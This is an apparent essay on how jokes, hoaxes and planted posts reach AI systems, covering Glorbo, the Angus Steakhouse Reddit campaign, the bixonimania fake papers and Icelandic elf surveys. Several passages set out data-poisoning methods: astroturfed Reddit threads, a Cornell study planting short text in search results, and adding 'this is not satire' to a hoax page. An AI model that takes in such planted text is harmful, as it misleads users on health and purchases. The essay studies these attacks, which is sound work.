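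It isn't clear how much this shows about language models, because nobody outside Z League knows what software wrote the article. The company never confirmed that it used AI, but the circumstantial evidence is good. Know Your Meme's *'World Of Warcraft' Players Troll AI Into Writing About Their Excitement* (2023) reports that the credited author, "Lucy Reed", was publishing 83 articles a day, an average of one every 17 minutes. Platformer found no contact details for the site's writers and thought the bland prose and heavy use of bullet points looked machine-made. A person was involved at some point, since Engadget's *Redditors troll an AI content farm into covering a fake 'WoW' feature* reports that the site added "(Satire)" to the headline before deleting the article.

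We don't know from this which model the site used or what instructions it had. If it was told to summarise how players were reacting to news, it could have done so whether or not it recognised the joke, just as GPT-OSS-20B wrote about drone birds while calling the idea obviously false. The safest conclusion is that Z League had no step where a person or machine checked whether the players were serious.

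A few days later, players of another game, Destiny 2, started praising a secret boss called Glorbo. Their posts were more convincing. One explained how to kill the boss quickly with a particular weapon, a grenade and a character's special move, and told players to hurry before the developer fixed the trick. None of the examples that Know Your Meme reproduces contains a request to bots. At least two more sites published articles about the boss. Know Your Meme calls these sites AI-driven too, but a hurried person who didn't play the game could have made the same mistake.

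Looking for a second source might not have helped. Kyle Hartline, a producer on World of Warcraft, tweeted that it felt good to finally talk about Glorbo, and that Blizzard was starting work on it when he joined almost 15 years earlier. A program that searched for confirmation from the game's makers would have found apparent confirmation from a named employee. The official update notes would have been a better check, since they are usually written seriously.

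### Angus Steakhouse

In late October 2024 a user of Reddit's London forum complained that influencers had ruined a sandwich stall in Borough Market. The queue now had over 200 people, many of whom photographed their food and threw most of it away. Another user suggested that influencers try the steak sandwich at Angus Steakhouse instead.

Londoners got the joke at once because Angus Steakhouse, a chain with branches in the busiest tourist districts, had been a byword for bad taste in restaurants since the 1980s. Within days the forum had several threads praising it. Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google’s AI* quotes a commenter who hoped that AI would learn from "the ringing endorsement that is this thread" and send tourists there. In *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can’t sleepwalk into a world*, Coffey (2024) quotes a note, apparently by the forum's moderators, saying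 that they had received many reports of spam but would leave one post up "with a heavy heart", although this meant sharing a beloved locals-only restaurant with the world.

The Londoners wanted AI systems to recommend the chain and tourists to follow the recommendation. Reporters could show only that the joke had reached Google's search results. For *Annoyed Redditors tanking Google Search results illustrates perils of AI scrapers*, Harding searched Google for the best steak sandwich in London and found Reddit at the top, with two of the Angus threads. Google showed no AI Overview for that search or for similar ones. This doesn't show that its system had detected a prank, because Google may have been limiting AI Overviews for restaurant questions in general.

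No published report seems to show an AI system recommending Angus Steakhouse because of the campaign. In November 2024 London Centric's *How a post on Reddit accidentally kickstarted the revival of Angus Steakhouse* concluded that the plan to influence AI recommendations "didn't even work", but described no tests. The same month a critic from The London Standard's *At the table* (2024) found a branch full and wondered whether the ruse was working. Cooper (2026), in *Angus Steakhouse has closed one of its iconic central London restaurants*, thought it had seemed to work, based on pictures of apparent queues on Reddit. Reddit is a poor source of evidence for those queues, since imaginary ones were part of the joke. Even if the queues were real, AI may not have caused them, because newspapers had covered the story heavily and sent their own reporters to eat there.

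The chain took the praise literally, or pretended to. London Centric describes electronic billboards that circled the city advertising the "best steak sandwich in London". The chain deliberately left out any sign that the people who had said so were joking, because the praise was more useful as advertising without it.

### Jokes with a machine as the outsider

A tourist who falls for the drop bear joke usually learns the truth in the end and can try it on the next visitor. A program that rewrites Reddit threads can't understand the joke or pass it on as one. When the Glorbo article appeared, the players laughed together at the site's owners. The London joke was meant to reach tourists through the machine. A tourist would pay for an expensive meal and never find out why, which makes this joke less friendly than the one about drop bears.

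The members of both forums also worked together to hide the joke from the machine by praising the invented feature or the unloved restaurant without explaining why. But some of them announced the plan in the same threads, partly because newcomers had to understand it before they could join in. The members were relying on the machine to collect their words without detecting the joke.

Glorbo is the simpler of the two to check, since the game either has such a feature or it doesn't. "Angus Steakhouse has the best steak sandwich in London" can't be checked that way. The restaurant exists and sells steak, and some diners sincerely like it. London Centric's reporter had a "perfectly nice" steak there for £51, including a side dish, a drink and service. Jay Rayner, a restaurant critic, told the site that the branches are "not awful" but that the same money buys much better food elsewhere. The praise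 misleads mainly by implying that Londoners eat there and want others to know. Of the three questions, the one that matters most here is whether members of the community believe the claim, and a fact-checker who looks only at the restaurant won't answer it.

Psychologists call the skill this requires *epistemic vigilance*. *Under the Influence* (2026), in a review of research on human judgment, describes it as monitoring other people's reliability and motives. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) separates vigilance about what a source knows from vigilance about what the source wants, and divides the second into the speaker's intentions and any incentive to deceive. Londoners know where to eat in London, so a system that checks only whether they know the subject will trust them. The clue to the deception is their incentive, because people who have just complained that crowds ruined their favourite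 sandwich stall have an obvious reason not to advertise the next one.

### Praise for money

By 2026 companies were planting serious praise on Reddit to influence the same AI systems. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, saying that companies selling these treatments were posting there to influence chatbots' answers. In one example from 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, somebody asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After people replied, the poster added a link to the app, saying that readers kept asking for it. A moderator believes that the app's makers started the thread and used bots to write some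 of the replies.

The cholesterol post and the steak posts are both insincere, but the members of r/biohackers didn't know that the cholesterol post was. The company needed them to believe it, because their sincere replies made the thread look genuine and because moderators delete advertising when they spot it. An advertiser therefore has good reason to leave out the hints that Londoners include to show each other they're joking. The possible harm is also greater, since people may inject what the chatbot recommends.

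In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured how little text such a campaign might need to mislead AI systems that run many searches and write a report with sources. For many topics, these systems kept returning to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. To avoid posting anything on the real web, the researchers added a sentence or so to search results before three openly available systems received them. One addition to a Reddit page advised people looking for Mexican food near Austin to choose Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. The resulting report called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

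When a search returned a short extract that the researchers had altered, 38 to 51 per cent of the reports mentioned the planted name. When they added the text to a complete Reddit thread, making up at most 4 per cent of it, 30 to 53 per cent of the reports mentioned the name. In a separate simulation with 460 questions about supplements, altering a single page led the systems to recommend a fake compound 10 per cent of the time. The team couldn't run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research products without planting false text on live pages, so the rates for the tools most people use are unknown.

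These results make the failure of the Londoners' steak campaign seem less reassuring. Dozens of eager writers had no demonstrated effect on an AI answer, but one dull sentence about Sol Azteca got into a report. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Harding's searches produced no AI answer and the Cornell figures count only cases in which the altered text reached the system. Still, nothing suggests that the campaign failed because an AI model detected the joke.

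### What a reader could notice

A careful reader could tell that the Glorbo thread was a joke without knowing the game, because the post asked bots to publish it. Readers who knew the game could also spot the duck and the wrong date for Hearthstone.

The Angus threads were a little harder to recognise as jokes. Commenters overdid the praise, and the moderators called the sandwich the greatest "known to mankind". One admirer wrote "Top notch beef from Angus, what a guy", as if Angus were the chef. Some posters claimed to have found a queue of over 200 people on their last two visits, which is what the original complaint had said about the stall in Borough Market. A reader who saw both threads could tell that somebody had copied the complaint and changed the restaurant. But in one thread's title, the poster says only that they went to find out about the hype and had never eaten a better steak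 sandwich. The title alone doesn't show that the thread is a joke, and a title is often most of what a search system passes on.

The sentence about Sol Azteca contains no cue. Zhang told 404 Media that such text is hard to distinguish from a real user's comment, and it would be unfair to expect a model to do so from the wording when people can't. The practical check is to look outside the text, for example to see whether the restaurant has an address. The researchers also tried simple automatic detectors, which didn't reliably find the planted text. Ignoring everything ordinary users had written blocked the attack but made the reports worse. A tourist who wants to know where Londoners eat would lose the honest recommendations as well as the jokes about Angus Steakhouse.

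A prank from February 2026 provides some evidence on whether models notice the cues that do exist. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. He had also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

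*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's report that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled and that the other chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to take the page more seriously. So they could pick up on absurdity, but they also accepted the author's claim to be sincere, which readers shouldn't trust from a hoaxer. These are one journalist's informal trials, with no count of how often each answer appeared.

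Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page saying she had won a later contest, but a chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his page won because other pages had repeated its claims, including his own BBC article explaining that they were false. If so, the system had treated an article exposing the joke as evidence that it was true.

A proper test would give models whole threads from the Angus campaign, mixed with threads in which Londoners sincerely rave about a restaurant, and ask which writers mean what they say. It would then repeat the task with only the titles and extracts that a search system supplies. The sincere threads matter because real enthusiasts exaggerate too, and a model that treated all such praise as a joke would be no use for finding restaurants. Current models would probably do well on the full threads, given how easily the GPT-5.6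 models explained The Betoota Advocate, but nobody appears to have run this comparison.

A model can give a tourist a useful answer even when it cannot determine the writers' motives. It could report that people on Reddit keep recommending Angus Steakhouse, that many of them seem to be joking to keep visitors away from places they like, and that critics consider the food ordinary for the price. A tourist who wants a steak near Leicester Square can then decide whether to eat there.

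## Bixonimania: a fake disease whose papers said it was fake

In the spring of 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake research papers about it. Like the players who praised Glorbo, she wanted to see whether machines would repeat a false claim. She left even plainer hints than they did, including the words "this entire paper is made up" in one of the papers. Within weeks several chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real disease.

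The idea came from her teaching. She told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast, that few of her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, understood how language models are built. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. She wanted students to be able to follow a made-up disease from a loose mention on a blog to a chatbot's answer that treated it as real. She thought the word might turn up eventually, but expected some kind of filter to keep the papers out.

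### The disease and its papers

Bixonimania supposedly gives people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. The name was the first cue that the disease was fake. La Nación (2026), an Argentine newspaper, reports that Osmanovic Thunström chose it because it sounded ridiculous. "Mania" is a term from psychiatry, so any doctor should have seen that no eye condition would be called that.

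She began in March 2024 by asking, in a post on the blogging site Medium, how many people suffer from bixonimania. Two preprints (papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them) followed. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April under the names of four invented authors, Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a model that detects the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92 per cent accuracy, and reports that roughly 1 in 90,000 people have it. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 6 May and describes a randomised trial in which people who spent up to twelve hours a day under a special lamp had noticeably pinker eyelids after four weeks.

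Google Translate renders the lead author's full name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as something like "lying loser". His listed employer is Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists. The stated funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" and from the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Sideshow Bob is a villain in *The Simpsons*. The first paper's acknowledgements include Professor Ross Geller, a character in *Friends*, and a professor at Starfleet Academy who lent the team her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.

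Other oddities could be jokes or carelessness. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red and leaves out nearly everything people call blue. The trial excluded volunteers with a known allergy to blue light. It also sorted people into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the real types run from I to VI.

### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature in April 2026, and most later accounts draw on that article. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the chatbots' answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

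Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave the prevalence as one in 90,000, according to La Nación. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, reports that Perplexity told a user 90,000 people worldwide have the disease. This looks like a garbled version of the same answer, but it happens to agree with the fake paper, because one in 90,000 of the world's eight billion people is about 90,000.

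Perplexity almost certainly found the claim by searching. Heilig, in *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, a guest article for the Medical University of Vienna's library, dates its answer to 27 April 2024, one day after the first preprint appeared, and nobody retrains a large model overnight. The figure in the answer is in the preprint's abstract, although it could also have come from the March blog post, given that post's title.

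Osmanovic Thunström set out to show students how text gets from the web into a model's training. But in the quickest results, a search system seems to have passed a new page containing the word to a model whose training hadn't included it. Copilot and Gemini could also search, so there is little reason to think that any of these models had come to believe in bixonimania in 2024. It would take other experiments to show whether training on false documents can produce that kind of belief.

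Later answers were more cautious, but not consistently. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but said a few days later that the disease was real. Two answers are weak evidence, because a chatbot's output is partly random and it may search the web one time but not the next. Someone would have to ask the same question dozens of times to find out how often each answer comes up.

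La Nación counts two other answers as signs of growing scepticism. Copilot replied that bixonimania was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity called it an "emerging term". Both answers hedge, but they still suggest that the disease is real. A patient who reads "not yet" will conclude that doctors are behind the times and will soon recognise the disease.

OpenAI told Nature that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Google said that it had always been open about the limits of generative AI, and that Gemini recommends seeing a professional about sensitive matters such as health. Gemini had advised people asking about bixonimania to see an ophthalmologist, who could have told them that the disease does not exist. As reported, neither company explained how its systems came to rely on the papers.

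### Where the warnings were

Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the methods section says both that the entire paper is made up and that its fifty participants are made up. The two statements are in different papers, and where each one appears matters if a search system passes on only part of a page.

| Part of the page | *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* | *Bixonimania* |
|---|---|---|
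| Notice at the top | Not peer-reviewed | Not peer-reviewed |
| Title | The disease's name | The disease's name and "an r-BS design" |
| Abstract | "Blue light" that is mostly green, yellow and red | The same, plus skin types "Q and Z" |
| Main text | "this entire paper is made up"; the disease's "fictional nature" | "Fifty made-up individuals"; "very made-up participants" |
| Funding and thanks | Sideshow Bob; Starfleet Academy | Sideshow Bob; two characters from the comedy *Silicon Valley* |

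Anyone who reads the whole first paper will find it hard to miss the joke. The data section describes the people in the photographs as "fictional", the results section says the paper is made up, the discussion says the disease is made up, and one item in the bibliography is labelled "Fictional Reference". But someone who reads only the abstract gets a definition, a cause, a prevalence and an accuracy rate, with no statement that any of it is invented.

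The second paper's title does contain a cue, "r-BS", which Osmanovic Thunström reads as "real BS". But medical titles are full of abbreviations, and here "r-BS" comes straight after "RCT", which stands for randomised controlled trial. A reader who doesn't know the joke will assume that "r-BS" is another kind of study.

The chatbots' reported answers from April 2024 contain three claims about the disease itself: that it is rare, that blue light causes it and that one person in 90,000 has it. All three are in the first paper's abstract. This fits the idea that the chatbots worked from an abstract or a search extract but doesn't prove it, because the same claims are also in the full paper and perhaps on the blog. None of the published accounts reports what text each system was using.

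To settle the matter, a researcher could give the same model the title, the abstract or the whole paper and ask "What is bixonimania?" each time. The experiment would also need a copy of the paper without the joke sentences. Without that comparison, nobody can say that the cues had no effect, because the chatbots might have repeated a fake paper without jokes more often. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

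The full text might not have been enough, either. A model that has to define a disease searches for sentences that define it. A remark in the results section that the paper is made up doesn't do that, and the sentences around it are about sensitivity and specificity. A clinical style may also make matters worse. Nurse.org describes a study in which 20 language models repeated and elaborated on false medical information more often when it was written like a clinical paper or hospital discharge note than when it looked like a social media post. Rudolf Baron Buxhoeveden, a surgeon in Buenos Aires, similarly told La Nación that models can take in and spread a text because its format and language look scientific.

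Even without noticing any of the jokes, the chatbots could have answered more carefully. The page had a notice at the top that nobody had reviewed the paper. A good answer in May 2024 might have read: "I can find this word only in a few blog posts and two unreviewed papers from a university I can't trace. If your eyelids stay pink, ask a doctor."

AI summaries of the experiment have also left out the cues. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has an entry on the experiment in its register of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). The entry's AI-written summary correctly calls the disease fictitious but doesn't mention that the fake papers said so themselves.

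### Naming the disease and describing the symptoms

The answers came from two very different tests. According to Smithsonian magazine, some came from asking about bixonimania by name and others from asking about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström made up the word "bixonimania", so in 2024 a search for it could find little except her own blog posts and papers. Google blamed a similar shortage of pages, or "data void", for its advice to eat rocks, but she had created this one herself. A system that always answers from the pages it finds will nearly always get questions about such a term wrong.

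Doctors have written a great deal about pink eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström started by describing only that symptom, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She replied that she wasn't in pain and that it was neither of those. It asked about screens, and she said she used them a lot and had been thinking of buying blue-light glasses. It then went through several more conditions, including hyperpigmentation, and only "eventually" arrived at bixonimania.

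That failure is much less alarming than some of the coverage suggests. Nurse.org claimed in a headline that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but its article gives no evidence for the number. Osmanovic Thunström had also steered the conversation by bringing up the glasses. If bixonimania were real, the chatbot would have handled it rather well by putting it at the bottom of the list, where a condition that affects one person in 90,000 belongs.

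Still, the second kind of mistake could do more damage when it occurs. In 2024 hardly anyone outside the project had a reason to type "bixonimania", and anyone who did could search for the word and wonder why so little came up. Someone who asks a chatbot about itchy eyes and is told they have bixonimania learns the word from the chatbot and may have no reason to doubt it.

The public accounts don't show how often either thing happened. They leave out the number of questions, the exact prompts, the model versions and the share of answers that treated the disease as real. The 2024 models are now very old, and testing a current model would prove little, as with the brick joke, because a Wikipedia page and dozens of news articles now explain the fake.

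### A citation in a medical journal

At least one group of human authors also believed the disease was real. In November 2024 Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in Cureus, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. They reported on 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in Mullana, India. In the discussion they wrote that bixonimania "is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism was under way.

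The Cureus paper cites the second preprint by its full title, including the "r-BS design". The sentence appears to summarize the preprint's abstract, which calls the condition "recently identified", links it to blue light and recommends further research into the mechanisms. The Cureus paper describes that research as already under way.

An AI system may have written the sentence, but a tired person who skimmed the abstract could have written the same thing. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, a post on an academic's blog, thinks the case suggests that some researchers let AI find references and never read the papers, which may be true. People also rarely check a source that agrees with their own data, and a disease caused by screens fitted what Banchhor and colleagues had found. Their patients with darker circles spent more time looking at screens, an average of 6.6 hours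 in severe cases against 3.1 in mild ones.

Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), identifies three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and states that the editors no longer trusted the work's accuracy or origin. The authors disagreed with the decision. Several accounts mention more than one citation, but they identify only this article, which cites only one of the two preprints.

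Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the disease by name. That is plausible, although she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after the citation. Much like the news agency's copy of the Cwmbran story, the Cureus sentence repeated the claim in a more respected publication, without the details that could have alerted readers. It left out Sideshow Bob, the made-up participants and the notice that nobody had reviewed the paper. The only remaining cue was "r-BS" in the bibliography.

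### Whether bixonimania was a joke

*The fake disease that fooled the internet*, published by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, calls the project "an experiment in lying". If that is right, the project may seem out of place beside drop bears. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that she wanted something credible to an AI system and to a person who wouldn't look closely, which makes bixonimania a hoax.

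Like a shared joke, bixonimania is obvious at once to the right reader. Doctors can see the joke in "mania", Bosnian speakers can see it in the author's name, and almost anyone who watched television in the 1990s can see it in the acknowledgements. But no community kept the joke going. Australians repeat the drop bear story to each other and to tourists, whereas in 2024 no ophthalmologists were warning junior colleagues about bixonimania as a joke. Two of the three questions therefore hardly arise, because no community was saying it and so there were no community beliefs for a chatbot to misdescribe.

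Heilig compares bixonimania to the stone louse, and the comparison shows how the two differ. The German comedian Loriot invented this stone-eating creature for a television sketch in the 1970s, and the editors of the Pschyrembel, a standard German medical dictionary, later gave it an entry. When they dropped the entry in the 1990s, readers protested and the editors put it back. The people who use the dictionary at work share the joke and keep it going, so a model would have to mention them to explain the stone louse properly.

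To recognize bixonimania as fake, a model needed only to notice that the papers said so. That should be easier than understanding the stone louse, which requires inferring something about German doctors, but only for a reader who has the whole paper. A model may explain drop bears perfectly and still present a fake disease as real after reading only an abstract. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how chatbots handle an unfamiliar source than about how well they understand jokes.

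### Two years online

Some critics regard stings that plant false papers as no better than other kinds of fraud. The particular worry here is that patients ask chatbots about their eyes, and none of them had agreed to take part in the experiment. Reuther also asks whether the preprints should have stayed online.

Osmanovic Thunström replies that she and her colleagues talked to doctors, patients and anyone else who could help make the project as harmless as possible, and that other people could use the same method maliciously. The choice of disease supports her, since bixonimania is described as mild and rare, with most sufferers recovering after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. No published account mentions a patient being harmed.

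The first preprint was less careful in claiming that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, which is real and sometimes contagious. Somebody with an eye infection who believed this could have worn tinted glasses for two weeks and infected others by sharing towels. The risk was probably small, because the chatbot in Osmanovic Thunström's own trials mentioned conjunctivitis first, but she could have avoided it by leaving the claim out.

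The length of the experiment is harder to defend. By May 2024 she had her answer about the chatbots, yet the papers stayed up for almost two more years. Leaving them up also showed that a false disease could get past a journal's reviewers, but three dermatologists lost a paper about 250 real patients as a result. They should have read what they cited, but a note at the top of each preprint in the summer of 2024 would probably have spared them, and the main result would have been just as striking.

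On 10 April 2026, within days of the Nature article, the server withdrew the second preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The preprint's page is still online, and its title now begins with "Withdrawn", so a search system that passes on only the title will also pass on the warning.

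## Icelandic elves and other traditions that are half believed

Bixonimania had no community behind it, but Icelanders have told stories about elves for centuries. Since 1974, researchers have asked them whether they think elves exist, and their answers show neither simple joking nor simple belief.

A visitor can meet the same uncertainty in a single conversation. In *“Elves Live Here.” On Modern Icelandic Elflore and the Shades of Belief*, the writer Nancy Marie Brown remembers a drive outside Reykjavik in 1986, when her host, a teacher called Thyri, pointed to some rocks on a fenced lawn and said, "Elves live there." Thyri also served whole singed sheep's heads for dinner and mimed eating an eyeball, so Brown was never quite sure when she was joking. Brown answers "Maybe, maybe not" to the question of whether Thyri meant what she said about the elves.

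### Fifty years of surveys

The parapsychologist Erlendur Haraldsson organised the first national survey in 1974. It went by post to about 1,130 people, and 902 replied, according to Gunnell (2024) in *Contact with the Dead in Iceland Past and Present*. Terry Gunnell, a folklorist at the University of Iceland, repeated most of the questions in 2006 and received 666 replies from 1,500 people. He worried that people interested in the subject had been more likely to reply, so in 2007 his students approached people themselves and collected 325 more questionnaires, with very similar results. In 2023 he used an online panel, and 2,792 people answered, about 45 per cent of those invited.

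All these surveys asked people whether the existence of *huldufólk* (hidden people) and *álfar* (elves) was impossible, unlikely, possible, probable or certain, rather than simply whether they believed in elves. The figures from 2006 onwards come from Gunnell (2024), in *Survey of Icelandic Folk Belief and Belief Attitudes*. The 1974 column combines figures from Brown and from *Elves in Cultural Vocabulary*, The Reykjavík Grapevine's interview with Gunnell, and excludes the 17 per cent who had no opinion.

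| Existence of elves and hidden people | 1974 | 2006 | 2007 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 12% | 15% | 14% | 27% |
| Unlikely | 22% | 24% | 20% | 28% |
| Possible | 40% | 35% | 39% | 25% |
| Probable | 18% | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| Certain | 8% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

The share of people who are certain that elves exist has hardly changed in fifty years, and neither has the share who say they have seen one, which was 5 per cent in 1974 and 6 per cent in 2023. But the share who call elves possible or probable fell from 58 to 37 per cent over the same period, and the share who call them impossible more than doubled. If the surveys are comparable, Iceland is losing its half-believers faster than its believers. The switch from post to an online panel may account for some of the difference.

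Gunnell's 2023 tables also include a 1974 column for this question, in which 48 per cent of respondents call elves probable or certain. The Icelandic version from the University of Iceland Social Sciences Institute (2024) has the same column, so the figure isn't a translation error. But it is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the figures above and with Gunnell's 2007 statement that belief had changed very little. At least one scholarly article has already repeated it, and a chatbot that retrieves the official tables could easily do the same.

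The English word "elf" is also misleading, because it suggests small people with pointed ears. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent saw no difference between elves and hidden people, and another 39 per cent weren't sure. More than half said hidden people look like humans and are about the same size. An outsider who pictures Christmas elves will find the tradition sillier than people who grew up with it do.

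### How "possible" became "believe"

The 2023 answers can support very different headlines, all accurate. About 8 per cent of Icelanders are certain that elves exist, 21 per cent think it is at least probable, 45 per cent think it is at least possible, and 73 per cent do not rule it out. The last figure includes everyone who called elves unlikely.

Foreign coverage tended to quote the larger numbers. In figures from the magazine Iceland Review, quoted by Boing Boing (2011), 37 per cent of respondents called elves possible, 17 per cent likely and 8 per cent definite. UCSB Geography's *Elves Block Icelandic Road Construction* correctly describes the combined 62 per cent as thinking it "at least possible" that elves exist. Gruber (2007), in *Iceland's Elves* for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, writes that most of the population "either believes in elves or at least refuses to rule out their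 existence". That is also accurate, but a reader who remembers only the first half of the sentence will think that most Icelanders believe in elves.

A yes-or-no question alone can produce the same result. In 1998 the newspaper DV asked, "Do you believe in elves?" Nine in ten people answered, and 54.4 per cent of those said yes. People who thought elves were merely possible had no suitable answer, and many of them seem to have said yes.

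Gunnell told The Reykjavík Grapevine that he was wary of the word "believe", because foreign papers would pick it up and report that all Icelanders believe in elves. His interviewer complained that they knew no one who claimed to. Gunnell agreed that very few people would say so, but added that "they won't deny it either". Jonas Moody, an American living in Iceland, wrote that he knew nobody there who believed in elves. In surveys at the time, about one person in four thought elves at least probable, so Moody probably knew some believers who hadn't mentioned it.

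### A rock in the garden

Gunnell suggests that journalists ask Icelanders a practical question. Suppose you want a hot tub in your garden, but you would have to blow up a big rock to make room for it. Then somebody tells you the rock is an elf rock. Do you still blow it up? He says people hesitate, including those who would never say they believe in elves.

Similarly, some Icelanders in the survey are apparently more open to the idea that disturbing certain places brings bad luck than to the existence of the elves usually blamed for it. In 2023, 52 per cent thought such bad luck was at least possible, while 45 per cent thought it at least possible that elves exist.

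Officials sometimes have to deal with these rocks as well. Brown describes how a road crew in Siglufjörður buried a rock known as the Elf Lady's Stone while clearing up after a mudslide in 2015. A worker was hurt, a river flooded the road and a television reporter sank to the waist in mud. At the town council's request, the road administration dug the stone out and hosed it clean.

This doesn't show that the councillors believed in the Elf Lady. They may have wanted to save a local landmark, please some voters or get into the newspapers, which they did. Even someone who strongly doubts the story could sensibly leave the rock alone if moving the hot tub two metres to the left costs nothing. The "you never know" group in the Dutch discussions of drink spiking reasoned similarly.

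The tradition also includes plain jokes. Björk passed on a friend's story that record executives ask Icelandic bands whether they believe in elves and sign the ones who say yes. The ethnologist Árni Björnsson has argued that modern elf lore is largely a way of making money from tourists. Yet when a *New York Times* reporter asked him about elves in 2005, he said he didn't believe there were supernatural beings but added, "I wouldn't rule it out."

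### Slender Man

People can also come to believe in something with a known author. On 10 June 2009 Eric Knudsen, posting as "Victor Surge", joined a thread on the humour site Something Awful where people were making fake paranormal photographs. He added a tall, faceless figure in a suit to two pictures of children and wrote captions about disappearances. Other users supplied more sightings, and within a few years there were stories, videos and games about the figure, known as Slender Man.

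The people in that thread knew they were writing fiction, but some later readers did not. In May 2014, two twelve-year-old girls in Waukesha, Wisconsin, stabbed a classmate nineteen times, and she survived. They told police that they had done it for Slender Man and feared what he might do to their families. Courts found that both girls were mentally ill and not criminally responsible, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary readers. But it shows that some people can believe a story that was written as fiction.

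A chatbot should therefore answer questions about Slender Man and elves differently. A child who asks whether Slender Man is real should hear that he isn't, and that Eric Knudsen made him up in 2009. The child doesn't need a balanced account of what other people think. Elves have no known inventor, and users who ask about them often want to know what other people think.

### Factual belief and religious credence

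The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen offers one way to describe a commitment that falls between joking and ordinary belief. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), he argues that people use the word "belief" for two different attitudes. A factual belief, such as the belief that a stove is hot, guides a person in every setting. It continues to guide them while they take up other attitudes, so a child pretending the stove is a spaceship still doesn't touch it. It also tends to give way when the evidence goes against it, whether or not the person likes the result.

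Van Leeuwen calls the other attitude religious credence. It works more like make-believe, although people hold it seriously. It guides their behavior mainly in particular settings, such as rituals. They can elaborate on it freely, and they often feel that good members of the group hold it. They also defer to special authorities more than to everyday evidence.

Van Leeuwen draws on Rita Astuti and Paul Harris's 2008 study of the Vezo people of Madagascar. Vezo adults were more likely to say that a dead man could still think and feel if they had first heard about his tomb and his family's rituals than if they had heard about his corpse. The setting seemed to change which attitude they drew on when they answered.

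Neil Levy, another philosopher, objected in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that ordinary factual beliefs depend on context too. People hesitate to step onto a glass floor even when they know it will hold them, and they forget or ignore things they know when nothing reminds them. If Levy is right, a belief that appears only in some settings may still be a factual belief that the person applies unevenly. This seems a serious difficulty, because much of the evidence for a separate attitude is that people apply their beliefs unevenly.

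Attitudes toward elves don't fit neatly into either account. Telling elf stories on a winter evening looks like credence, but people also hesitate to blow up a rock for a hot tub, which is a practical decision. They may have a factual belief with low confidence, such as "probably not, but why risk it?" One person may also hold different attitudes on different days. The theory still gives a reader reason not to assume that someone who fails to act on a belief was lying or joking.

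The wording of a survey also matters. In *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann report that people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu tended to prefer a word like "believe" for religious claims and a word like "think" for everyday facts. An Icelander who says yes to "Do you believe in elves?" may not be estimating how likely elves are to exist.

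### Answers that people don't mean

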